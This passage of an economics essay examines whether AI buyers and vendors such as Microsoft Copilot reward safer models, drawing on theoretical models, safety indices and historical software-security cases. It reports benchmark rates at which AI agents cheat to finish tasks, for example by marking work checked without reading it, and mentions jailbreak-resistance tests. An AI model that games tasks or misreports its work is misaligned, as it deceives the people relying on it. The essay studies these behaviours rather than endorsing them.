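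Microsoft has sometimes shown users less about which model they are using. In early July, Menard found that the GPT model names had disappeared from Copilot Chat's menu (*Microsoft 365 Copilot Model Picker Changed*, 2026). The options were now "Auto", "Quick response", "Think deeper" and, for some users, Claude Opus. The names were back for at least some people a day later, according to Collab365's *Copilot Chat model picker swaps GPT names*. After GPT-5.6 arrived, Office Watch complained that customers couldn't tell which of the model's three versions they were getting. On GitHub Copilot's free and student plans, automatic selection is now the only option, according to GitHub's *Changes to model selection for Free and Student plans* (2026).

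The defaults matter even more, because many administrators never change them. On 5 November, Lamanna (2026) wrote in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* that Claude was off by default in the EU and the EFTA countries. Less than a month later, ChangePilot's *Microsoft 365 December 2026 Updates* (2026) warned that Microsoft would turn it on from 9 December for customers in those countries and the UK who had not chosen a setting. Customers who had allowed Claude only in the Office apps will get it throughout Copilot.

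A lab's reputation therefore has little influence on these customers. A claims handler who gets a wrong date from Copilot will probably blame Copilot, even if the same mistake would be less common with another lab's model. The insurer might value a safer model at well over $2 per seat and still not act on that preference, because it doesn't know which model it has. The lab has to persuade the few people at Microsoft who choose the models, and they care about safety only as far as Microsoft's interests or their own principles lead them to.

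### Whose safeguards apply

A model keeps its trained behavior, including its tendency to refuse dangerous requests, wherever a vendor uses it. The vendor adds its own instructions and filters. For example, when Microsoft added Grok to its Office apps for testers in September, it applied its own system prompts and guardrails, according to Windows Central's *Grok is officially inside Microsoft Word and Excel*. Contract terms and monitoring depend on how the customer gets the model. The table is based on Microsoft's documentation and an answer on Microsoft's support site about Foundry, its cloud marketplace for models.

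| Route | Whose terms cover the data | Who processes it |
|---|---|---|
| A preview model that Microsoft hosts itself | Microsoft's | Microsoft |
| Claude in Copilot, standard models | Microsoft's | Anthropic, under Microsoft's oversight |
| Claude Fable 5 in Copilot | Anthropic's | Anthropic, which also stores prompts and answers |
| Claude through Foundry | Partly Microsoft's, partly Anthropic's | Anthropic |

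One product can also combine safeguards from two labs. Microsoft built Cowork with Anthropic, using Claude and the same harness as Anthropic's own desktop agent. Since July, Cowork's preferred model has been OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Protection against prompt injection depends partly on the harness, which limits what the agent can do, and partly on whether the model recognises a malicious instruction. Anthropic's tests of Claude in that harness don't show how well GPT-5.6 performs in it, so Microsoft has to test the combination.

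The standard terms protect the insurer's files by letting an outside lab use customer data only for the service Microsoft hired it to provide. Depending on how the contract defines that service, this restriction could also make it harder for the lab to investigate misuse.

Anthropic insisted on more access for Fable 5, keeping prompts and answers for 30 days on every platform that offers the model, and for up to two years if its classifiers flag them as violating its usage policy. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* reported that Anthropic said the records would help it detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. Outsiders benefit if this stops an attack, but customers have to accept that another company stores their prompts.

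Microsoft restricted its own employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers examined the retention policy. Microsoft's documentation lists Fable 5 in Copilot as a preview model that is off by default, like other models whose labs retain data. An administrator has to switch it on and accept Anthropic's terms. So a lab can get a large vendor to accept its safeguards, but it may lose the default position and most of the sales that come with it. This is also the clearest case so far of integration weakening other labs' incentive to adopt safeguards, because a rival without the retention rule would have faced one fewer obstacle.

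### When platforms turn models away

A large vendor is much better placed than most of its customers to test models. If a thorough evaluation costs $1 million, the insurer would have to spend $1,000 per employee, while a vendor with 10 million seats would spend 10 cents per seat and every customer would benefit. A large vendor can also bargain for changes. Anthropic now works under Microsoft's terms in Copilot and is moving its processing for European customers into the EU, changes the insurer could hardly have demanded alone.

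Microsoft has used this position mostly to protect buyers. It kept Claude off by default in Europe while the data left the region. In early 2026, it withheld Claude from its US government clouds because the service lacked certification under FedRAMP, the federal security programme for cloud services. Neither restriction concerned how Claude would respond to someone planning an attack.

The Chinese lab DeepSeek is a partial exception. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a US Senate hearing in May 2025 that the company barred employees from using DeepSeek's app because of worries about data security and propaganda. Propaganda can also harm people outside the company. Microsoft still offered DeepSeek's open-weight model through its cloud, and Smith said Microsoft had altered the model to remove harmful side effects. Few customers have the expertise to change a model this way, and outsiders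 can't easily judge how well the changes worked.

Grok is a harder test of whether vendors reject labs with poor safety records. buckleyPLANET's *Grok Bot versus Claude* (2026) reports that the model posted antisemitic content in July 2025. From late that year, people used its image tools to make sexualised deepfakes of real people, including minors. Regulators in several places opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. Microsoft still added a Grok model to Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, in February 2026, and brought Grok to Word, Excel and PowerPoint in September.

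Microsoft did take precautions in the Office apps. Administrators have to enable Grok, and Microsoft did not offer it in the EU, the EFTA countries or the UK during testing. Grok's worst incidents involved public posts and images, which are less relevant when an accountant uses it to check a spreadsheet, and Microsoft's guardrails may well make it safe enough for that. But SpaceXAI can still earn money from Microsoft's customers after failing to protect other people, so Microsoft's safeguards reduce the pressure on SpaceXAI to improve its own.

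A low price gives vendors a reason to overlook such a record. Microsoft's marketplace listed Grok 4.1 Fast at $0.20 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, prices low enough to attract companies that build agents for large volumes of routine work.

Vendors have more reason to care about harm to people who aren't their customers when they have promised to pay for it. Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment defends customers against certain copyright claims over Copilot's output, including output from Anthropic's models. Most copyright holders are not Microsoft's customers, but under this commitment a model that copied their work could cost Microsoft money. Microsoft has made no comparable promise for the damage a hijacked agent might do to someone else's systems.

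### Who may read the company's data

An assistant that can't read a company's messages is less useful, however safe its model is. In Salesforce's *New survey finds data gap limits workplace value as AI adoption accelerates*, 60% of workers who used both built-in and separate AI tools said that secure access to company data would improve their work. Salesforce, which owns the workplace chat service Slack, has a commercial interest in this result because it sells AI tools that work inside its own software. But few people who have asked an assistant about a client without giving it access to the client's file would dispute the result.

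The company that runs the software can decide how much of that data competing assistants get. In May 2025, Slack changed the terms for its API, the interface through which other programs read its data. The new terms barred outside applications from exporting messages in bulk, keeping long-term copies, or using the data to train language models. This was a problem for companies that sell search across all of a customer's software, because they normally copy documents into an index in advance.

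Security is a good argument for such limits. A second copy of every Slack message gives hackers a second place to steal messages from, and customers may not want their conversations in anyone's training data. But the limits also make competing assistants worse, while Slack's own AI features don't depend on the interface that the terms restrict. If security were the only aim, Slack could let outside companies keep an index if they met the same security standards as its own products and the customer agreed.

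In the example with two assistants, suppose the separate one loses access to the buyer's chat messages and its value falls from $30 to $26. The buyer now gains $1 from it, compared with $7 from the bundled assistant. The lab's safety advantage would have to be worth more than $6 per seat instead of $2, even though neither model's safety has changed.

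## When a safer model earns its cost back

In the examples so far, the insurer knew which lab had the safer model and what that safety was worth. A lab deciding whether to pay for safety can't count on the insurer knowing either. It can charge more for safety only if the buyer benefits from it, can verify it, and can't already get it from rivals at no extra charge.

Suppose extra safety work costs a lab $2 per seat per month and is worth $3 to the buyer, because the assistant leaks less data and makes fewer mistakes. If the buyer can see the difference and no rival offers it, the lab can charge up to $3 more and keep up to $1. Once every rival has done the same work at the same cost, competition brings the extra charge down to $2. The lab still covers its costs, but it no longer earns anything for having been first, and rivals that copied a published method never paid to invent it.

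The $2 depends on the lab's size, because much safety work costs the same however many people use the model. A programme that costs $24 million a year comes to $2 per seat per month for a lab with one million seats, but only 50 cents for a lab with four million.

### When buyers can't check

Suppose that several labs advertise the extra safety but only half of them provide it. A buyer who can't tell them apart has an even chance of getting a $3 benefit, so it pays at most $1.50. The labs that do provide the safety spend $2 to earn $1.50, so they stop. Then none of the labs advertising the extra safety provide it, and buyers have no reason to pay for the claim.

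Akerlof (1970) explained in *The Market for Lemons* that when buyers judge each product by the market average, the returns to good quality "accrue mainly to the entire group" of sellers, and the seller who paid for the quality gets only a small part of them.

A mostly honest market has the same problem. If three out of four labs had done the work, buyers would pay up to $2.25 per seat, and an honest lab would make 25 cents. A lab that only claimed to have done it would make the full $2.25, so every honest lab could earn more by quietly stopping.

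A well-known lab risks its reputation if it cheats on safety, which gives buyers some reason to trust it. But this works only if failures become public and customers can trace them to the lab, which is difficult for someone who uses Copilot without knowing which model it runs on. Insurers and certifiers can also check some safety claims for buyers.

Better information doesn't solve the problem when most of the benefit goes to people other than the buyer. If the safeguard still costs $2 per seat but is worth $1 to the buyer and $5 to everyone else, society would gain $4 per seat from it. But even a buyer who fully understands the safeguard would pay only $1 for it, so the lab would lose $1 on every seat.

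So hidden quality and externalities need different remedies. A trustworthy test could restore the $3 sale, but the $1 sale requires a buyer who cares about harm to strangers or a rule that makes someone pay for it.

### One price for different buyers

Buyers also differ in how much they value safety, and a lab that charges them all the same price has to decide whose preferences to follow. In 1975 the economist Michael Spence showed that a monopolist in this position chooses quality to suit the marginal buyer, the one who would leave if the price rose slightly, even if the average buyer wants something quite different.

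Suppose half of a lab's seats are at banks, which value the extra safety at $10 per seat, and half are at marketing agencies, which value it at $1 and are close to leaving. On average, the safety is worth $5.50 per seat and costs the lab $2. But the lab can raise its price by only $1 without losing the agencies, so it would lose $1 per seat by adding the safety. It could instead charge the banks $10 more and let the agencies go, but that would leave it better off only if it had been earning less than $8 on each agency seat.

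If the banks were the buyers close to leaving, the bias would run the other way, and the lab might provide more safety than the average customer wanted. Labs aren't monopolists, but integration makes Spence's point more relevant to them. A bank with a dozen agents built around one model is unlikely to leave, so its wishes influence the lab less than those of a customer that can switch by editing a setting. In 2026, many of the customers most ready to move work elsewhere wanted cheaper tokens.

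A lab can sometimes avoid the problem by selling two versions. For example, it can offer activity logs and encryption keys only in an enterprise plan. This is harder to do with behaviour that the lab trains into a model all its customers share.

Differences between buyers can also help a safer lab. In 1982 the economists Avner Shaked and John Sutton showed that companies can soften price competition by offering different levels of quality. Suppose two labs offer identical assistants that cost $20 per seat to provide. They can compete only on price, so they undercut each other until both charge $20 and make no profit. Then one lab adds safety, which raises its cost to $22. Buyers value that safety at between $0 and $7 per seat, spread evenly across the range. If each lab sets its most profitable price given the other's price, the safer lab charges $26 and the other charges $23. Buyers who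 value the safety at more than $3, four sevenths of the market, choose the safer lab. It makes $4 on each seat, and its rival makes $3.

The less safe lab therefore profits from the difference too. If it copied the safety work, both labs would have the same product at a cost of $22, and the price war would resume until neither made a profit. It does better by staying less safe and selling to the 43% of buyers who care least about safety. This is bad for people outside the contract, because anyone who wants to misuse a model can use the less safe one.

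A seller can also earn a premium by selling more at the same price. Metrick and Zeckhauser (1999), in *Price Versus Quantity*, found that better mutual funds and better car makers sold more than their competitors without charging more per unit. In their theoretical work, high- and low-quality sellers may set the same price when only some buyers can recognise quality.

If a fifth of buyers can judge safety and choose the safer of two labs, and the rest split evenly, the safer lab gets 60% of the market instead of 50%. If safety costs $2 per seat, the extra sales cover that cost only if the lab was making more than $12 profit per seat before. Price cuts like those of 2026 can therefore make safety less profitable even if buyers value it as much as ever.

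### Tsoy's model of a lab and its customers

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) combines several of these forces in one model. In it, a single lab supplies a language model to competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it for customer service. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, and the lab bears none of that harm. The lab gains from safety only because the agencies will pay more for a safer model.

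The model has four stages:

1. The lab decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each agency bargains with the lab over the fee for access.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add with its own data.
4. The agencies compete by choosing how much to sell.

Everyone looks ahead, so the lab takes the later bargaining into account when it decides how much to invest.

For each unit an agency sells, accidents add *b*/*n*^β to its costs, where *n* is the amount of safety data behind the agency's version of the model, *b* sets how expensive accidents are, and β measures how quickly more data prevents them. Halving the accident cost takes twice as much data if β is 1 and four times as much if β is 0.5. The lab's data count for less than an agency's own because they are less relevant to selling holidays. In a typical case, 10,000 of the lab's examples might help as much as 100 of the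 agency's.

An agency keeps adding data until one more example costs as much as it saves. This gives a total of

(β*bA*/λ)^(1/(1 + β)),

where λ is the cost of an example and *A* is the profit the agency loses when its unit cost rises by one dollar. With β at 1, the formula is the square root of *bA*/λ, so accidents that cost four times as much lead to twice as much safety data. The agency subtracts whatever the lab has already contributed and pays for the rest.

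Because of that subtraction, every improvement by the lab replaces an equal amount of the agencies' work as long as they are still adding data of their own. This saves the agencies money but doesn't make the chatbot any safer for travellers. The lab makes the final product safer only when it does more than the agencies would have wanted to pay for themselves. This becomes more likely as the lab gains customers, because the same training serves all of them.

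Competing agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from the others, so part of its gain is their loss. With ten agencies whose services are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β at 1, the formulas imply that each does twice as much safety work as the industry would choose acting together. If the benefit to customers from lower prices and greater supply is also counted, the excess is only about 3%.

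More competition does not always lead to more safety, because adding agencies reduces how much each one sells and so gives each less reason to invest.

The lab has the opposite problem and may invest too little. It pays the full cost of its training but has to share the benefit when it bargains over fees. Suppose the lab has the same bargaining power as the agencies and charges each a flat fee on top of computing costs, and suppose its data are as useful as in the example above. Then, while the agencies are still adding data, the lab does only a quarter of the safety work that would maximise everyone's combined profit. The agencies would be better off if they jointly paid the lab to do more, but each negotiates separately, and none wants to pay for a benefit its competitors will share.

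Tsoy also finds that labs invest more under flat fees than under per-token fees. Per-token fees raise the cost of each sale and discourage use, which leaves less profit to share. In the ten-agency example, the lab keeps half the gain under a flat fee and about 41% under a per-token fee.

### What Tsoy's results mean for regulation and rivalry

Regulation looks fairly benign in this model. If the law requires agencies to meet a stricter safety standard than they would have chosen, safety rises to at least that standard and the lab doesn't cut its own safety work. If the law requires more of the lab, agencies may do less, but total safety never falls. Fines increase investment in safety by making accidents more expensive. Subsidies also increase it, and one paid to the lab can make up for what the agencies fail to pay it. Very strict rules reduce profits, which can slow adoption or drive the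 lab out of the market. These results assume perfect enforcement.

Making the lab liable for accidents does not always increase safety. If the law moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the lab, the lab recovers the money through higher fees, and safety stays the same. Adding new liability to what the agencies already bear increases safety when training can prevent most of the accidents. When it can't, the extra cost mainly makes the business less profitable, and investment may fall.

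Real buyers can choose between labs, and Tsoy argues in an appendix that this would change fees but not investment. An agency with another offer can bargain for a lower price, but the value of an extra safety example stays the same. However, this version of the model assigns agencies to labs before anyone invests, so it leaves out competition to attract customers by being safer, which could create a safety premium.

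The argument also seems incomplete if several labs divide the customers. A lab has more reason to invest in safety when it serves more agencies, so each of two labs with five agencies should have less reason to invest than one lab with ten. Tsoy also has to assume that something makes switching labs difficult, because otherwise the labs would cut prices until none earned anything from serving agencies. In this model, some lock-in therefore helps pay for safety. An agency that uses an open-weight model has only the safety training it does itself, which generally leaves it with less safety in total.

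Tsoy limits the analysis to everyday errors and excludes catastrophic risk. This matters because if a stranger uses the chatbot to plan an attack and the agency pays nothing as a result, *b* in the formula is zero for that kind of accident, and the agency invests nothing to prevent it. The lab doesn't pay either, so it has nothing to gain from preventing the attack. Tsoy's results support the view that markets can pay for safety that protects the buyer, but they give no reason to expect markets to pay for the safety of others unless the law or public anger makes the harm expensive for someone in the supply chain.

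### When rules backfire and reputation becomes a handicap

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) reaches a more worrying result with a similar pair of players, a lab and a company that adapts the lab's model. The two agree on how to share the revenue, the lab invests in safety, and then the company adds to that investment. A safer final product earns more revenue, but each further improvement in safety costs more than the last.

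Suppose each unit of safety brings in $2 million, which the two sides split equally, and adding *x* units costs a side *x*² million dollars. If each side decides independently how much to add, each adds half a unit. The product then has a safety level of 1, and each side earns $750,000.

A regulator then requires the company to reach a safety level of 0.9, which is lower than the level the product already had. The lab can now do nothing and leave the company to reach 0.9 alone. The lab's profit rises to $900,000, the company's falls to $90,000, and the product is less safe than before.

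If the regulator instead requires the lab to reach 0.6 and the company to bring the product to 1.2, each adds 0.6 and earns $840,000. Safety and both sides' profits rise because each can rely on the other to contribute. Laufer and colleagues find the same pattern in their simulations, where a rule that applied only to the adapting company lowered safety in two of three industries.

Tsoy finds no such backfiring and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. Much of the difference probably comes from when the parties bargain. In Laufer and colleagues' model, they fix their shares before the lab invests, so the lab loses little by leaving the work to someone else. In Tsoy's model, they bargain after the lab invests, so a lab that has done less gets a lower fee. Buying access to a finished model is closer to Tsoy's case, while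 a contract that covers several future models is closer to Laufer and colleagues' case, in which rules can backfire.

A lab's own reputation doesn't matter in either model. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) examines how reputation affects new competitors. It assumes that an established lab needs a safer model than a newcomer to avoid a scandal, because the established lab has more users and attracts more attention from regulators. Each lab trains on a mixture of examples, some labelled with the most useful answer and some with the safest. When the two conflict, the established lab has to give up some usefulness.

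A newcomer can therefore match the established lab's performance with less data. Even if the established lab had unlimited data, the newcomer would need only a finite amount. In one range of the model, doubling the established lab's data increases the amount the newcomer needs by only 68%, based on a figure that other researchers estimated from real language models. Beyond that range, giving the established lab more data doesn't increase the amount the newcomer needs.

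Jagadeesan and colleagues present this as good for competition, but it is less good for safety. Public scrutiny makes the leading lab careful, which gives an opening to a lab that faces less scrutiny. That lab's advantage disappears if both labs must meet the same standard, and it shrinks as the safest answer and the most useful answer become more alike.

### What buyers can see

Each lab chooses which tests to run and report in its own system card, so even an expert may find two labs' cards hard to compare.

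In theory, labs with good safety results should force the others to publish theirs. Suppose three labs' safety is worth $3, $2 and $1 to buyers. If none of them publishes, buyers assume the average and pay each lab $2, so the best lab gains by publishing. Buyers then value the other two at $1.50 each, so the middle lab publishes as well, and buyers can infer that the last lab's safety is worth $1. But this works only if buyers can trust what labs publish and treat silence as a bad sign.

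Many suppliers of AI agents don't seem to fear that reaction. *Only 4 of 30 Leading AI Agents Publish Agent-Specific Safety Documents* (2026), a press release on the AI Agent Index, reports that just four of the 13 most autonomous systems disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself. For agents that control a web browser, 64% of the safety information sought for the index was missing. Most of these suppliers document the underlying model, but a company that lets an agent send emails also needs to know how the whole product behaves.

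Outside ratings could help buyers who can't evaluate the documents. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI (now SpaceXAI), DeepSeek and Mistral failed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives scores of 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, on a scale where an A is 4.

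The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is one of the few sources that would help a buyer who wanted to reward labs for protecting other people. One of its six areas is existential safety, or preparation for AI that could threaten humanity's survival, and no company scored above a C− there. The index is less useful to an insurer worried about its claims files, because it grades companies rather than models and its criteria include things like whistleblower protection. Each expert decided how to weight the criteria, and the institute publishes only their average grades, so a buyer can't see how far they disagreed.

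The failing grade doesn't seem to have hurt xAI much, since it still gained customers on Ramp in October. Those customers may never have seen the index.

### How much models differ

Tests of individual models come closer to what a buyer needs. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes results for 78 models on up to 17 benchmarks, and the company keeps the test questions private so that labs can't train on them. One benchmark runs agents through 25 scenarios and counts how often they cheat to complete an ordinary task. The table compares Gray Swan's November results for four models with the grades their labs had received in July.

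| Model | Lab's overall grade | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | C | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | C | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | C | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | C | 18.6% |

Google and OpenAI have the same letter grade, but one of Google's models cheated 23 times as often as one of OpenAI's. One of Google's two models also cheated more than twice as often as the other. A buyer who chose a lab by its grade would miss both differences, and a software vendor that swapped one model for another from the same lab could change the risk considerably.

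Models also differ in how well they resist misuse. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found that the cost of defeating safeguards varied more than a hundredfold across four leading models, although competitors already used the defences that the weaker models lacked. In a public competition that Gray Swan held in November, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the most resistant model and 11.4% against the least resistant.

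The evidence on open-weight models is less consistent. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation in which GLM-5.2, from the Chinese lab Z.ai, was only a few months behind leading closed models in capability but far behind in safety. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* found open-weight and closed models broadly similar in safety, except on biological risks. That comparison covered a wider range of models, many of them well below the frontier, so both findings could be right. A company choosing a cheap model for routine work may face a smaller safety gap than one replacing the best closed model.

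Outsiders can therefore measure safety differences between labs. But if competitors already have the defences a weaker lab is missing, that lab could catch up whenever it chose to spend the money, and the safer lab's premium might not last long.

### Whether safety makes a model more useful

Gray Swan classifies cheating by agents under loss of control, but it is also a reliability problem for the insurer, because an agent might mark a medical report as checked without reading it.

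Suppose the insurer's agents handle 10,000 claims a year, and each instance of cheating costs $50 to find and correct. At the rates in the table, the best model would cheat 80 times and the worst 1,860 times. The worst model would therefore cost the insurer $89,000 more a year, or about $7.40 per seat per month. The test scenarios may encourage cheating more than claims work does, and at a tenth of those rates the difference would be only 74 cents. Safety work that costs $2 per seat would easily pay for itself at the rates in the table, but not at a tenth of them.

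This is the best case for a market that pays for safety, because the buyer notices the failures and has to repair the damage. Outsiders would also benefit if training an agent not to cheat on claims made it less likely to break rules elsewhere. GPT-6.2 Astra did better than Gemini 4 Neon both on cheating and on resisting requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. But these are only two models, and the lab with the better results may have spent more on each kind of safety separately.

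Safer models also aren't always less capable. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back* ranked Gemini first on nearly all general capability tests but behind other leading models on safety. Claude was close behind on capability and first on safety. If safety made models much less useful, the safest model would be unlikely to rank so high on capability. However, a comparison between labs can't rule out that Anthropic might have made a more capable model if it had cared less about safety.

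Theorists disagree about how much safety training reduces a model's usefulness. Jagadeesan and colleagues assume that safety and usefulness partly conflict. They cite the alignment tax, which is the performance a model can lose when a lab trains it to behave as people intend, for example because it hedges too much. Tsoy assumes that labs can avoid most of this loss by mixing in data that preserve the model's other skills, so that more safety training only reduces mistakes. That assumption fits an agent that learns not to fake its results, but it fits less well when a user's request could be either dangerous or legitimate, because the model can't learn who is asking from more training data.

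Wrong refusals can be expensive. If the insurer's 1,000 employees each make 20 requests a day on 200 days a year, a filter that wrongly blocks one request in 1,000 will block 4,000 a year. If each block wastes five minutes of an employee's time at $60 an hour, the insurer loses $20,000 a year, more than the $13,500 that better safety testing was worth in the earlier procurement example. Tests that count only successful attacks don't measure this cost, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score.

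## Security and safety in earlier technology markets

Public safety scores for AI models are too new to show whether they change what companies buy or what labs build, but older technology markets have a longer record. Netscape and Slack lost ground to products that came with Microsoft's software, BlackBerry lost to phones that were less secure at first, and outsiders exposed weaknesses in Zoom's software and in cars. The relevant facts in each case are whether integration beat the safer or preferred product, who was harmed, what made the seller act, and how long it took.

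### Internet Explorer and the worms

In 1995, most people browsed the web with Netscape Navigator. Microsoft gave away its own browser, Internet Explorer, and built it into Windows. In its 1999 findings in the government's antitrust case against Microsoft, a federal court noted that PC makers typically installed Windows on a computer and sold the two together at a single price. New PCs therefore typically came with Internet Explorer.

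The court found that the most efficient ways to distribute browsers were to have PC makers install them and internet providers bundle them. It concluded that Microsoft wanted both groups to promote Internet Explorer "to the exclusion of Navigator" (US Department of Justice, 2006). In an email quoted by FindLaw, James Allchin, a senior Microsoft executive, said he wanted Windows 98 to appeal to PC makers so much that "Netscape never gets a chance on these systems". Navigator's share of browser use fell from roughly 80% in early 1996 to about half by the summer of 1998. By 2002, Internet Explorer had more than 90%.

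Microsoft's bundling of its browser with Windows beat Navigator, which users had preferred but which wasn't clearly safer. The bundling also weakened security. The court found that Microsoft had mixed browser code into Windows more than any benefit to customers justified, which made it easier for a virus that entered through the browser to infect the rest of the system.

Microsoft released Internet Explorer 6 in August 2001 and did not release another major version for five years. That fits the argument that sellers have less reason to improve a bundled product. Firefox, a free browser that promised better security, appeared in November 2004 and had about a tenth of browser use a year later. It took minutes to install, so even a mild worry about security was reason enough to try it.

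Attacks on Microsoft's server software had more serious consequences. In July 2001 a worm, a program that copies itself between computers, began spreading through a flaw in IIS, Microsoft's web server. CERT's *"Code Red" Worm Exploiting Buffer Overflow In IIS Indexing Service DLL* explains that each infected server scanned random internet addresses for others to attack. A company that neglected its own server therefore put other people's servers at risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *Worms and Wildly Insecure Software* cites a count of more than 300,000 infected computers in two weeks, including some at the US Defense and Justice Departments.

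A worm called Nimda followed in September. Gartner told companies hit by both worms to look for alternatives to IIS immediately, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Gartner* (2001). Gartner analyst John Pescatore conceded rival servers had flaws too, but thought IIS cost more to own because it needed patches so often.

Cherry (2001) reported in *Get Secure, Stay Secure* that Microsoft reviewed its security tools and held conference calls with key customers. On 15 January 2002, Bill Gates sent all employees a memo, which The Register printed in full in *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002). He wrote that when they had to choose between adding features and resolving security issues, "we need to choose security". In *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, Cherry (2002) counted this as Microsoft's third security initiative in a year. The security expert Bruce Schneier warned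 in *Results, Not Resolutions* (Schneier on Security, 2002) that Microsoft would have to earn trust, and that progress towards it is harder to judge than a list of features.

In February the Windows division stopped its normal work so that about 9,000 developers could concentrate on security. Microsoft put the cost at around $100 million, about a third of 1% of its revenue that year. The problems continued, and in 2003 the Slammer worm infected tens of thousands of machines within minutes. Microsoft had released a patch months earlier, but many customers hadn't installed it.

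eWeek's timeline has Microsoft moving to monthly patches in October 2003 and formalising a new development process in January 2004. Under that process, a team independent of the developers must review a product's security before its release, according to Microsoft's *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*. Windows XP Service Pack 2, a free update that turned on a firewall by default, arrived in August 2004, three years after Code Red. Microsoft had moved engineers to it from the next version of Windows.

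Even then, IBM told its staff to wait before installing the update because the company had to check that its business applications would still work. Integration can delay a safety improvement even when the customer keeps the same supplier and pays nothing extra.

### Why Microsoft acted

Customers' complaints played a part. *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative* (Swoyer, 2002) quotes Dan Kusnetzky of the research firm IDC, who was surprised that Microsoft was only now responding to users who had complained loudly for some time. In March 2002, John Gilligan, the US Air Force's chief information officer, warned that the Air Force would give its business to suppliers with better security. O'Reilly's *Enough Is Enough*, a chapter from a book about the new development process, also credits customers' demands, though a company would probably prefer that explanation to admitting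 that worms had embarrassed it.

Microsoft's accounts show little sign that many customers left. Its revenue grew by 10% in fiscal 2001, 12% in 2002 and 13% in 2003. Microsoft (2004) reported revenue growth of 14% for fiscal 2004, and 20% growth in new Windows Server licences in the last quarter of that year. Perhaps customers couldn't leave, or Microsoft acted in time to keep them. Insurers didn't apply pressure either. After the worms of 2001, eWeek reported that no insurance broker or carrier had said it would change its approach to IIS.

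Customers' threat to leave Microsoft was most credible in web servers, where the open-source Apache was free and more widely used than Microsoft's IIS. It was weakest on desktops, where a company would have had to replace or rewrite years of Windows applications. Yet Windows XP Service Pack 2 was for desktops, so the fear of losing existing customers can't fully explain Microsoft's security work.

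Gates's memo suggests another motive. He was trying to sell .NET, a new platform for web services, and wrote that people wouldn't be willing or able to use Microsoft's other work unless .NET was trustworthy. He also mentioned companies that were slow to adopt e-business because existing platforms weren't good enough. If this was the main motive, Microsoft invested in security to win new business. In the two-year example of switching costs, the safer lab likewise earned its premium from new customers, not from those who had already integrated a rival's model.

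Competition from Linux may also have helped, though much of it was over cost. eWeek's *Microsoft Sees Open-Source Threat Looming Ever Larger* reports that Microsoft attributed Linux's growing acceptance to PC makers' need to cut costs. By 2004, Microsoft's *Shareholder Letter* was citing analysts who considered Windows cheaper to own and more secure than Linux.

Microsoft, a dominant and deeply integrated company, spent money on security, and outsiders benefited because fewer infected machines attacked them. But the flaws that harmed outsiders also disabled customers' own servers, and Microsoft received so many calls for help that at one point it bused engineers to its customer support centre to handle them.

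### BlackBerry loses its lead

BlackBerry made about 20% of the smartphones sold worldwide in 2009 and less than 0.1% at the end of 2016. Banks and governments had bought its phones largely for their security. A BlackBerry server in the customer's office encrypted email on its way to the phone, and administrators could enforce rules on every device or wipe a lost one.

The first iPhone, released in 2007, had almost none of this. Apple added remote wiping and support for Microsoft's corporate email system in 2008, storage encryption in 2009, and better tools for managing phones in bulk in 2010. In October 2012, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement said it would replace the BlackBerrys of more than 17,600 employees with iPhones. The Pentagon cleared Apple's devices for its networks in May 2013.

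By then BlackBerry was far behind in software. When it launched a new operating system in January 2013, it offered about 70,000 apps, compared with more than 775,000 for the iPhone.

For many corporate buyers, security seems to have been a minimum requirement. Apple only had to become secure enough for an IT department to approve, even if BlackBerry was still more secure. An AI lab that leads in data protection could lose its advantage the same way, and probably faster, because its rivals can add activity logs or customer-held encryption keys without designing new hardware.

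BlackBerry was also the product most integrated with companies' email, yet it lost to the iPhone, so the most integrated product does not always win. Employees bought their own iPhones and asked their employers to support the phones. IT departments could refuse only until the iPhone met their requirements.

We can't tell from the BlackBerry case how much buyers valued security, because BlackBerry fell behind in touchscreens, web browsing and apps at about the same time. An insecure phone also mainly harmed its owner and the owner's employer. If they accepted slightly weaker security for a much better phone, they may have been right.

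### Slack, Teams and a five-year complaint

Slack sold workplace chat as a separate subscription. In 2017, Microsoft launched a competitor, Teams, as part of its Office suites for businesses, at no extra charge. Teams quickly caught up in daily users, according to the companies' own figures.

| Period | Slack | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2019 | 10 million | 13 million (July) |
| Autumn 2019 | 12 million | 20 million |
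| April 2020 | No comparable figure | 75 million |
| October 2020 | No comparable figure | 115 million |

Microsoft and Slack counted users differently, and many people who joined Teams in 2020 came for video meetings during the pandemic. Figures from before the pandemic are therefore better evidence of the effect of bundling, though even they don't isolate it from the effect of the product's quality. Slack kept growing even though most new users of workplace chat went to Teams. Its revenue rose by 43% in the financial year that ended in January 2021, shortly before Salesforce completed its purchase of the company.

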